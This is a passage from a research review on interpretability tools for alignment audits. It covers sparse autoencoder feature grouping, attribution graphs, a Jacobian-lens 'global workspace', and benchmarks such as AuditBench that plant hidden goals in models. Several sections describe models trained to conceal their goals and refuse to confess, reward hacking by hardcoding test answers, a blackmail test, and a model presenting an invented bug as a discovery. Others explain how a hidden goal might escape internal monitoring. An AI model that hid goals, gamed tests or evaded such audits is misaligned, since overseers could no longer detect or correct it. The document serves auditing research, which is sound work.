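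They also mapped the neighbours of the internal-conflict feature, the one that led the model to admit it couldn't forget a word. The neighbours were about romantic struggles, divided loyalties and catch-22s. "Dilemmas" would be an accurate name for the group, but an auditor looking for the cause of a false statement would probably skip a group with that name.

Another way is to group features that tend to be active together. Suppose two features are each active on 1,000 of 10 million tokens. If they were unrelated, they would overlap on 0.1 tokens on average, so an overlap of 50 would be strong evidence of a connection. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Yuxiao Li, Eric Michaud and colleagues counted how often features of a small Gemma model were active in the same stretches of text. One large group consisted mostly of features for mathematics and code. Features that were active together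 also tended to have similar directions, so the two measures partly agree. But features for "refund" and "apology" could often be active in the same conversation without meaning similar things.

Rare features are hard to group by co-occurrence. If a feature was active on only three tokens in the sample, there is almost no record of what it occurs with, so its group is close to arbitrary. A feature for a rarely used hidden goal could easily have this problem.

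Groups can also reveal things that single labels don't. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) grouped features by direction in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found that the models' representations of the days of the week form a circle, with the days in order, which separate labels such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" would not have shown.

### Splitting and absorption

Features are hard to group because they have no natural size. Larger dictionaries split them into narrower ones, as in the San Francisco example, and researchers call this feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, which responded mainly to digits, to letters, and to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The single feature would be enough for someone cataloguing topics, but an auditor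 worried about secret messages would want the third. The coarse label doesn't show that the model makes this distinction.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. David Chanin and colleagues (2024), who named it, found a feature in a Gemma dictionary that was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. The gap around "state" that one of Kim and colleagues' experts noticed looks like another case of absorption.

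The sparsity penalty encourages these gaps. In an invented example, (1, 0) is the model's direction for "begins with S" and (0, 1) is its direction for the meaning of "short", so the activation for "short" is (1, 1). Two separate features rebuild this activation at a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature pointing along (1, 1) rebuilds it with a strength of about 1.41, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a special feature for "short" that includes the first letter, and the general "begins with S" feature stays off.

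The label "words beginning with S" would fit every excerpt on which the general feature is active, so those excerpts would not reveal the exception. A "deception" feature could similarly fail to activate on falsified test results. Grouping by direction might put the two features in the same group. In the illustration, their cosine similarity is 0.71, which makes them close neighbours. But if the activation for "short" were (1, 3), because the word's meaning mattered more than its first letter, the similarity would be only 0.32.

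In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others could only replace existing features that carried similar information. A larger dictionary therefore contains both new features and finer versions of old ones. The researchers suggest either looking for better units by other methods or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. The second option suits the base64 case, where the right level of detail depends on the question.

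### Dictionaries with levels

Leask and colleagues also trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rewrites each feature as a sum of a few more basic ones. For example, the feature for Einstein became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

A meta-SAE described 49,152 features of GPT-2 with 2,304 more basic ones. At a minute each, a person could read the smaller set in 38 hours instead of 819. But it explained only about 55% of the variance of the original directions. It described a feature for Einstein with "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which would also describe Max Planck, so whatever distinguishes the two is presumably in the other 45%. Similarly, a feature for lying to an evaluator might become "lying", "tests" and "reports", which doesn't tell a reader who is lying to whom.

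Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian dolls, build the levels into one dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) arranged the features in nested groups, each containing the previous one. Training requires every group to rebuild the activation without help from the features outside it:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + sparsity penalty

Here x̂₁ uses only the features in the smallest group, x̂₂ those in the next, and so on. This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains "begins with S" but not "short". When the activation is (1, 1), turning on the general feature reduces the squared error of x̂₁ from 2 to 1, so training keeps it on as long as the sparsity penalty is small enough. Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption than in ordinary dictionaries, but somewhat worse reconstruction.

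The smallest group of a Matryoshka SAE is probably the closest thing to an automatic table of contents. But training selects features for that group by how much they reduce the average error over a large amount of text, which favours common features. A feature that matters in one conversation in a million would almost certainly be in an outer group, if the dictionary contained it at all.

### Summaries of summaries

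A language model could instead summarise the labels in batches, then summarise the summaries, since it can't read all 34 million at once. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI used this approach to summarise whole books. The results were sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people.

With batches of 100, a dictionary of 34 million labels shrinks as follows:

34,000,000 → 340,000 → 3,400 → 34 → 1

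Suppose one label describes a rare but important feature, and each of four rounds of summarising has a 50% chance of keeping it. With these invented odds, the label has only about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of reaching the final page. If each round had a 90% chance of keeping it, the overall chance would be about 66%. For a 90% chance overall, each round would need about a 97% chance of keeping it.

Larger batches would need fewer rounds, but a label is presumably less likely to be mentioned when it is one of 1,000 in a batch. If five labels carried the same warning and their odds were independent, the chance that at least one appeared in the final summary would rise from 6% to about 28%. The odds probably wouldn't be independent, though, because a model that drops one odd label as unimportant is likely to drop similar ones. A summary is supposed to leave out whatever is unusual in its batch, which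 would include a label for a hidden goal.

A summary written to answer a stated question keeps more of the relevant labels. In the first round, the model could list every label that might be related to deceiving people, with its feature number, instead of describing what the labels have in common. If later rounds only joined the lists, nothing on them would be lost. At the invented rates from the earlier label search, the final list would include 90% of the relevant labels but have about 34,000 entries. Summarising those in the ordinary way would take three more rounds and cut an important label's chance of being included to about 11%. Testing the features on the list would be better than summarising it again.

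The auditor also has to ask the right question. As a precaution, they could ask for anything else that seems out of place, or keep all the intermediate summaries and investigate any branch that seems odd. Both precautions would still miss a branch whose summary sounded ordinary.

### Attribution graphs

Grouping features is more manageable when researchers only have to explain one response, which is the purpose of attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features replace the model's neurons. For each prompt, they then add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce and fix the model's attention at the values it had on that prompt. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that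 output differently.

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's strength and w(s→t) is the weight connecting them. Because attention is fixed, a target feature's input is simply the sum of its incoming edges. But even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

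To prune the graph, the researchers estimate how much each node influences the output through all possible routes. They make all the edges positive and scale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a route is the product of its edges, so a route with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If A is now the table of scaled edges, the total influence over routes of every length is

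B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Researchers shrink the graph by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. For one prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and had a completeness score of 0.70, where 1 means the graph accounts for all the important inputs. A looser setting kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87, and a stricter one kept 27 and scored 0.58.

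People then merge related nodes into supernodes. In the main example, the prompt supplies the N of the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the model has to complete the rest. Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one. On a prompt about digital cameras, the first letter would be irrelevant and the differences between the three features might matter.

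A supernode therefore describes what its features do on one prompt, which the features' labels may not mention. For example, in a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the supernode for Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping features automatically by their directions and by their connections, but found no automated method that produced all the groups they needed. They also generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

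The finished diagram omits much more than the pruned graph does. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because they had deliberately left out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise an arithmetic problem. Fixing the attention also hides why the model attended to one word rather than another. For example, "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, probably because it acts mainly through attention.

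Even the choice of transcoder can hide a mechanism. On a prompt about Copenhagen, an analysis with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these repeated steps, which made the graph much easier to read but hid the mutual strengthening. If this strengthening also happens in the model itself, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

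Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and report that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They fixed the labels and feature groups before measuring the effect of suppressing each group, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. When they suppressed the Dallas group in a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the Texas group weakened but the group for naming a capital was largely unaffected, as the diagram predicted. The test shows that the groups have separate effects, but it can't determine how many other mechanisms the diagram omits.

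### Automating the supernodes

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. If only a quarter of the graphs give insight and the others take as long, each useful graph takes four to eight hours of work. That is reasonable for investigating a serious incident, but not for screening thousands of ordinary responses.

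Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to group features in Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first labels each feature using five excerpts and the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges or removes groups. It can leave out features that seem irrelevant. The process costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for a dense one, compared with $70 to $140 for a person at the rate Kim and colleagues paid.

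They compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a model had to use a group's description to pick its member from ten feature labels. It was right 67% of the time for human groups and 81% to 83% for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them by comparing labels, while people can group features that have different labels but the same role. In a second test, the model had to recognise excerpts that activate a group's features, and it scored about 82% for both kinds of group. The automatic groups are probably about as coherent as the human ones, but neither test measures whether the groups explain the answer.

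The team also tried 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as working out that Dallas is in Texas before naming the state's capital. The automatic grouping produced a group for the missing state or country for 97 of them. Suppressing these groups generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely. This is good evidence that the method can find a step when researchers know which step to expect.

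It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features works out the last digit while another estimates the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is roughly the right size but has the wrong last digit. Merging both sets under the label "addition" would be accurate but would hide how the model adds. A safety case could go wrong in the same way if a summary merged features for detecting a test with features for changing behaviour during one.

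Other methods use more than the labels. ADAG groups neurons by their attribution patterns. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a method that groups features that respond similarly to a set of specially written prompts. Both methods could identify shared roles that labels miss, though the second depends on a person or model writing the right prompts.

Patel and colleagues also tried their method without a question in mind. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read ten chosen using the ratings. They found two worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt never mentions water. At $0.05 a graph, annotating all 1,000 would cost about $50, while people would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours. But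 reading ten graphs doesn't establish how many of the other 990 were interesting.

### A level of description the model may use itself

All these methods require researchers to choose the level of detail. In July 2026 Anthropic published evidence that models may have a natural level of detail of their own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes that a small set of internal representations, each tied to a word the model could say, carries much of the model's deliberate reasoning. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

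They find these representations with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activation h affects the model's final activations at the same token and later ones, then average this effect over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J, and the lens computes

lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J × h))

The function norm rescales the activation, W_U gives every token a score as before, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to mention something from the activation's effect in one particular sentence.

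Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction under the lens, and typically about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The J-space is the part of the activation that such a small set can rebuild, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variance. Few features in a sparse autoencoder have directions that align with the J-space, and the others are mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. If the proposal is right, an auditor would have a better reason than harmless-looking labels to set aside much of a dictionary.

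The main evidence comes from changing the J-space and observing how the model's answer changes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

A spider direction found by other means might have worked just as well. To check, the researchers built representations of such intermediate concepts without the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts, and swapping the outside part did so in 28%. When they also held the concept's J-space values fixed, swapping the outside part did so in only 6%. The inside part typically made up just 10% to 15% of the representation's variance,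 so share of variance was a poor guide to importance here.

The model also seems to use the same representation for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap.

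Other tasks hardly use the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's summary for general readers somewhat overstates the effect of removing the J-space when it says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without it. Removing the most active directions brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but barely affected scores on multiple-choice exams, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

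The J-space could give an auditor much less to read than the explanations from a natural language autoencoder. At 25 words per token, a 10,000-token transcript produces 250,000 words for one layer, which would take about 17 hours to read, compared with roughly 250 hours for the autoencoder's explanations. Many of the words also persist from one token to the next. In a version of the blackmail test, "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional" all appeared in the lens before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

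But a list of words doesn't show how the words fit together. "Fake" appeared both when Claude Opus 4.5 was reading search results that an auditor had made up and when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to insert an invented bug into some code and present it as a discovery. An auditor would have to read the transcript to tell whether the model was detecting a deception or planning one. The lens also shows only concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a plan without a convenient name might not appear clearly. The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists.

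The researchers don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, or that every sophisticated plan has to pass through it. In their experiments, one skill bypassed it. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when a question required the length of a line. A well-practised habit of deceiving people might bypass the J-space in the same way, and the researchers can't yet predict which computations will use it.

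## Whether tools that read internals find goals planted for a test

Feature labels, NLA explanations and lists of words from the J-space all give an auditor clues, but with a model in ordinary use there is no known answer to check them against. Researchers therefore train a hidden goal or behaviour into a model and ask an investigator to find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can score the whole investigation.

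Researchers can also check whether looking inside a model reveals anything that talking to it doesn't. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides its goal during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one. This is a good reason to want tools that read internals, but it doesn't show that today's tools work. To test them, researchers give some investigators the tool and others only a chat window, then compare how often each group gets the right answer.

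### How such a test works

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in many replies. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular situations.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. Many of the models confessed when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them not to. A milder version of this training used rewritten conversations in which the model revealed nothing. A stricter version also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting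 them and two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and instructed to identify the planted behaviour. In its basic form, it can only chat with the model under investigation and write that model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The researchers then add one tool at a time. In each run, the agent writes 25,000 tokens, not counting what the tools return, and then submits ten guesses. Another language model marks the run a success if any guess matches the true answer. The agent investigates every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

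Every agent gets ten guesses, which is generous. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and succeed 71% of the time without asking a question. The agents don't see the list, but they can include common complaints about chatbots, such as flattery, among their guesses without penalty. The differences between tools are therefore more informative than the success rates themselves.

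### Which tools helped in AuditBench

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools didn't read internals at all:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
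| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and may reveal things it has learned not to say in conversation. The helper model generates 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns the results to the agent. On models that had learned from documents, the success rate was 87% after the milder training against confession and 83% after the stricter training. These high rates make sense, since a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 can be expected to write more of them.

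Five of the tools used the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into a list of likely words. After the milder training, these tools raised the average success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. After the stricter training, agents with these tools did worse than agents that could only chat, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained models.

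Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful of the five, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any group of models but helped in individual cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. Its labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But activation oracles led to 14 successes on the same model, and two of the tools with a helper model led to 15.

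This example may also overstate how well the tools work, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned them on 12 of the 56 models, including the one that opposed regulation. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole benefit on document-trained models, because the 12 included just as many conversation-trained models, and the tools didn't help with that type.

The hardest targets were the conversation-trained models with the stricter training. Agents succeeded on them in an average of 22.2% of runs, and no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain chat. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest group could have concluded that it was ready for use.

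### The 2025 agents and the test of natural language autoencoders

AuditBench did not include natural language autoencoders. Anthropic tested those on a single model, which it had also used to test its earlier auditing agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) introduced three such agents. One, an investigator, can chat, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it found signs in the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

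To win, the investigator had to find the hidden goal behind such quirks. It did so in 10–13% of runs, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of several investigations. If the runs were independent, at least one in a group of four or five would succeed about 42% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four human teams had earlier solved a version of the test.

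Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that those agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the data used to plant the goal, but failed with one trained without the documents that described the goal. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mostly as a complicated way of searching for those documents. Developers might have no such documents in a real case, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor could succeed without them.

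Their target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that aims for high scores from its reward model, the system that rates answers during training. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. For example, they score recipes higher for including chocolate and score answers lower for advising the user to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide why. To succeed, an auditor must show that the model has learned its odd habits exploit known errors in reward models, not just find a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes.

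The auditing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave it different combinations of chat, an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a search tool for the training data. They trained the NLA and the sparse autoencoder only on general text, not on the invented documents. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports using a fixed set of rules. Two of the researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until Opus's grades matched theirs.

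Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when they had an NLA and in less than 3% when they did not, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found explanations that described the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder surfaced only features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, and did not reliably raise the success rate, whether or not agents had access to the training data.

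When agents could search all the training data, an NLA also raised their success rate. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. An NLA did not help them further, and they did better than agents that could search everything. The agents seemed to expect misalignment to come from the later stages of training, so those with access to all the data mostly searched the wrong part.

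This is the best evidence so far that a tool for reading internals can lead an auditor to a hidden goal. But at a success rate of 12% to 15%, an auditor who ran the agent 20 times could expect only two or three correct reports, and would have to work out which ones they were. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the agents found, but it did help them connect a quirk to the reason for it.

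It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. Because the verbalizer started from the misaligned model, it already contained information about the Oxford study and might mention it whatever activation it received. One result that counts against this is that NLAs that read a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, although the verbalizer presumably started with the same information. A more direct check would be to give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentions reward models. An auditor who only wants to find the goal may not care where the answer comes from, but a verbalizer that describes the goal whatever activation it receives would be useless for judging whether the goal influenced a particular reply.

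### From a clue to a correct conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the agent succeed. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. To reach the right conclusion, the agent has to notice a clue, choose the right explanation over others that also fit, and test it.

Agents often use the tools too little or too poorly to notice anything. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper model. When the agent could choose the first words of the model's reply, it often picked words the model would probably have used anyway.

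A tool can also produce so many misleading clues that the agent investigates the wrong thing. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. Summaries from Petri, which puts models through staged scenarios, largely about high-stakes sabotage, had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half used some of their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. For a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, the summaries raised the number of successful identifications from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs, but for a model that put a high value on animal welfare, the number fell from 60 to 37.

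Even a relevant clue may not suggest the right explanation. One model wrote programs that passed the tests for impossible problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder surfaced a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is a good clue for someone who already knows about the hardcoding. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tried an impossible problem. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

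These steps multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool surfaces a useful clue in 80% of runs, the agent notices it in 60% of those, chooses the right explanation half the time, and then tests it properly 70% of the time:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

A perfect tool would raise the success rate only from 17% to 21%, while an agent that always chose the right explanation would double it to 34%. So developers might gain more from improving the agent than the tool.

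Many tests of interpretability tools measure only whether a tool's output contains clues to the planted behaviour. To score the logit lens, for example, researchers often have a language model that knows the behaviour pick out the relevant words, then add up the probabilities the lens gives them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scores the logit lens this way, and has a judge that knows the behaviour rate how relevant an activation oracle's description is. Such scores are useful for comparing tools and take far fewer resources than full investigations. But an auditor doesn't know which words are relevant, so a high score doesn't mean that an auditor would find the behaviour.

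### How the method of planting changes the result

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to read from a model's internals. Researchers typically add it last, by training the model intensively on one subject, whereas a goal that arose in ordinary training would probably develop alongside everything else the model learned.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters. The researchers used two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk with seven training methods, adjusting the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each method. For the most realistic method, they changed part of the data for one of OLMo2's original training stages so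 that it looked as if it had always contained the quirk, and then reran that stage. They could do this because all of OLMo2's training data is public.

They then tried to find the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Their success depended strongly on the training method, the quirk and the model. Models trained with the more realistic method were often harder to read than those trained in the usual ways. Most differences between the other methods were not consistent across quirks and tools.

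The researchers also taught clean models the quirks by training them to imitate conversations with the quirky ones. These new models were generally far harder to read, even though the researchers tried to make each one show its quirk as often as the model it imitated. Models that behave alike can therefore differ a lot in how readable they are, and results from only one kind of planted model could depend more on how the quirk was planted than on how well the tool works.

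These models are tiny by current standards, and a quirk such as a fondness for submarines is not a hidden goal. A goal that shaped much of a model's behaviour might leave larger traces than these quirks did. It is also unclear which planting method best resembles ordinary training. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a success rate from one planted model applies to others. The target model in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test had also learned about its biases from invented documents, and document-trained models were the easiest to audit in AuditBench.

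### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested similar tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had Claude Opus 4.6 flag surprising replies. An agent then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what caused the reply. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled it.

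The researchers used these experiments to test tools that read a model's internals. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. It worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions on either of the two models in the main test. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools, but found none.

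The tools' clues misled the predictor about as much as they helped it. The tools' descriptions nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but almost never connected the two. The NLA explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted quirks are easier to find because they show up as something that doesn't belong. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the conversation. The names "max" and "min" were in the prompt, so their presence wasn't odd, and an auditor still had to work out that they caused the mistake.

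This is strong evidence against relying on the tools to explain ordinary mistakes, but weaker evidence about hidden goals. A model with a hidden goal of pleasing its reward model might well represent reward models in conversations about unrelated topics, such as omelettes, and an auditor could notice that just as easily if nobody had planted the goal. The test also excluded steering (changing the model's internals), because that would have come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict.

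The researchers also re-examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, including the Russian replies. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA's explanations may still help an auditor decide which of several guesses to pursue, but a tool should have to beat a good guess from a model that has seen none of the internals. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that current tools such as activation oracles don't clearly help auditing agents, and treats this as an open problem.

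### What the investigators already know

Investigators in these tests usually know that there is something to find. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent's task is to find it. The agent never has to decide whether a model is normal, and the test does not penalise it for nine wrong guesses. In a real audit, each wrong guess could start an expensive investigation of a harmless model.

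Knowing that a behaviour is there probably raises agents' success rates both with and without a tool, so the comparison may still be fair. But it could also hide the harm done by a noisy tool. An agent with this knowledge can keep looking when one clue leads nowhere, but without it the agent might take the first odd clue as proof.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had information that an ordinary auditor wouldn't. They trained their NLA for the test on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The choice of layer mattered a lot, because explanations from NLAs for a later layer didn't mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers, at considerable cost, or happen to pick a suitable one.

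Published tests can also leak into the training data of the models used as auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor partly because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced their test model. Newer auditors may have been trained on text about that model and about AuditBench's 14 behaviours, so their success rates could rise without any improvement in the tools.

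The planted behaviour may not be the only unusual behaviour in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent could find a real problem and get no credit for it. The measured success rate would then be too low.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, but a model that hides its goal is harder to catch.

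### A test that would settle more of this

A better test would include models with nothing planted in them. One team could prepare, say, 60 models with hidden goals and 60 that had received a similar amount of harmless training. It would plant the goals in several ways, including by mixing them into ordinary training data, and make sure that each goal showed up in behaviour about equally often. A second team would audit all 120 models without knowing how many had a hidden goal. It would have to choose its layers, prompts and tools beforehand, using other models.

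For each model, the auditors would submit one answer and a probability that the model has a hidden goal. Some auditors could only chat with the model, some would also have a helper model that writes prompts, and some would have chat, the helper and an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. If auditors with an NLA accused none of the 60 clean models, their false-alarm rate would be below about 5%, with 95% confidence. If they accused none of only 20 clean models, the rate could be as high as 14%. If the NLA helped on models with goals added at the end of training but not on those with goals mixed into ordinary data, its current success rates would be weak evidence of how well it finds goals that nobody planted.

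Researchers could also use problems that arose by accident and that they later explained. The early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian are a good example, because the faulty training data is now known. Anthropic could give those versions to auditors who haven't heard the explanation, and compare those who have an NLA with those who have only the conversations. But a bug in the training data is not a goal, and to test the tools on a goal that nobody planted, researchers would have to wait until someone discovered one in another way, such as through an incident. They could then use it only if the developer had kept the earlier versions of the model.

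## Whether finding nothing shows that nothing is there

When an auditor finds a hidden goal in a model, other people can test the finding by experiment, but they have no finding to test when the search turns up nothing. The model may have no hidden goal, or the search may have missed it, and a developer about to release the model would like to know which.

To conclude that a model has no hidden goal, auditors would ideally have tools that cover everything a goal could depend on, and labels or explanations that would make the goal recognisable. Incomplete tools and labels could be enough if auditors knew how often their whole search misses a goal that is there, because that miss rate would include the misses caused by the gaps. Nobody knows the miss rate for goals that arose in ordinary training, so the gaps still weaken the conclusion that a model has no hidden goal.

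### Concepts without a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested the coverage of their dictionaries by looking for features for things that Claude 3 Sonnet certainly knew. They gave the model a name, took the five features most active on the name's last token, and had a person judge whether any of their labels was specifically about that name. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the dictionary with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

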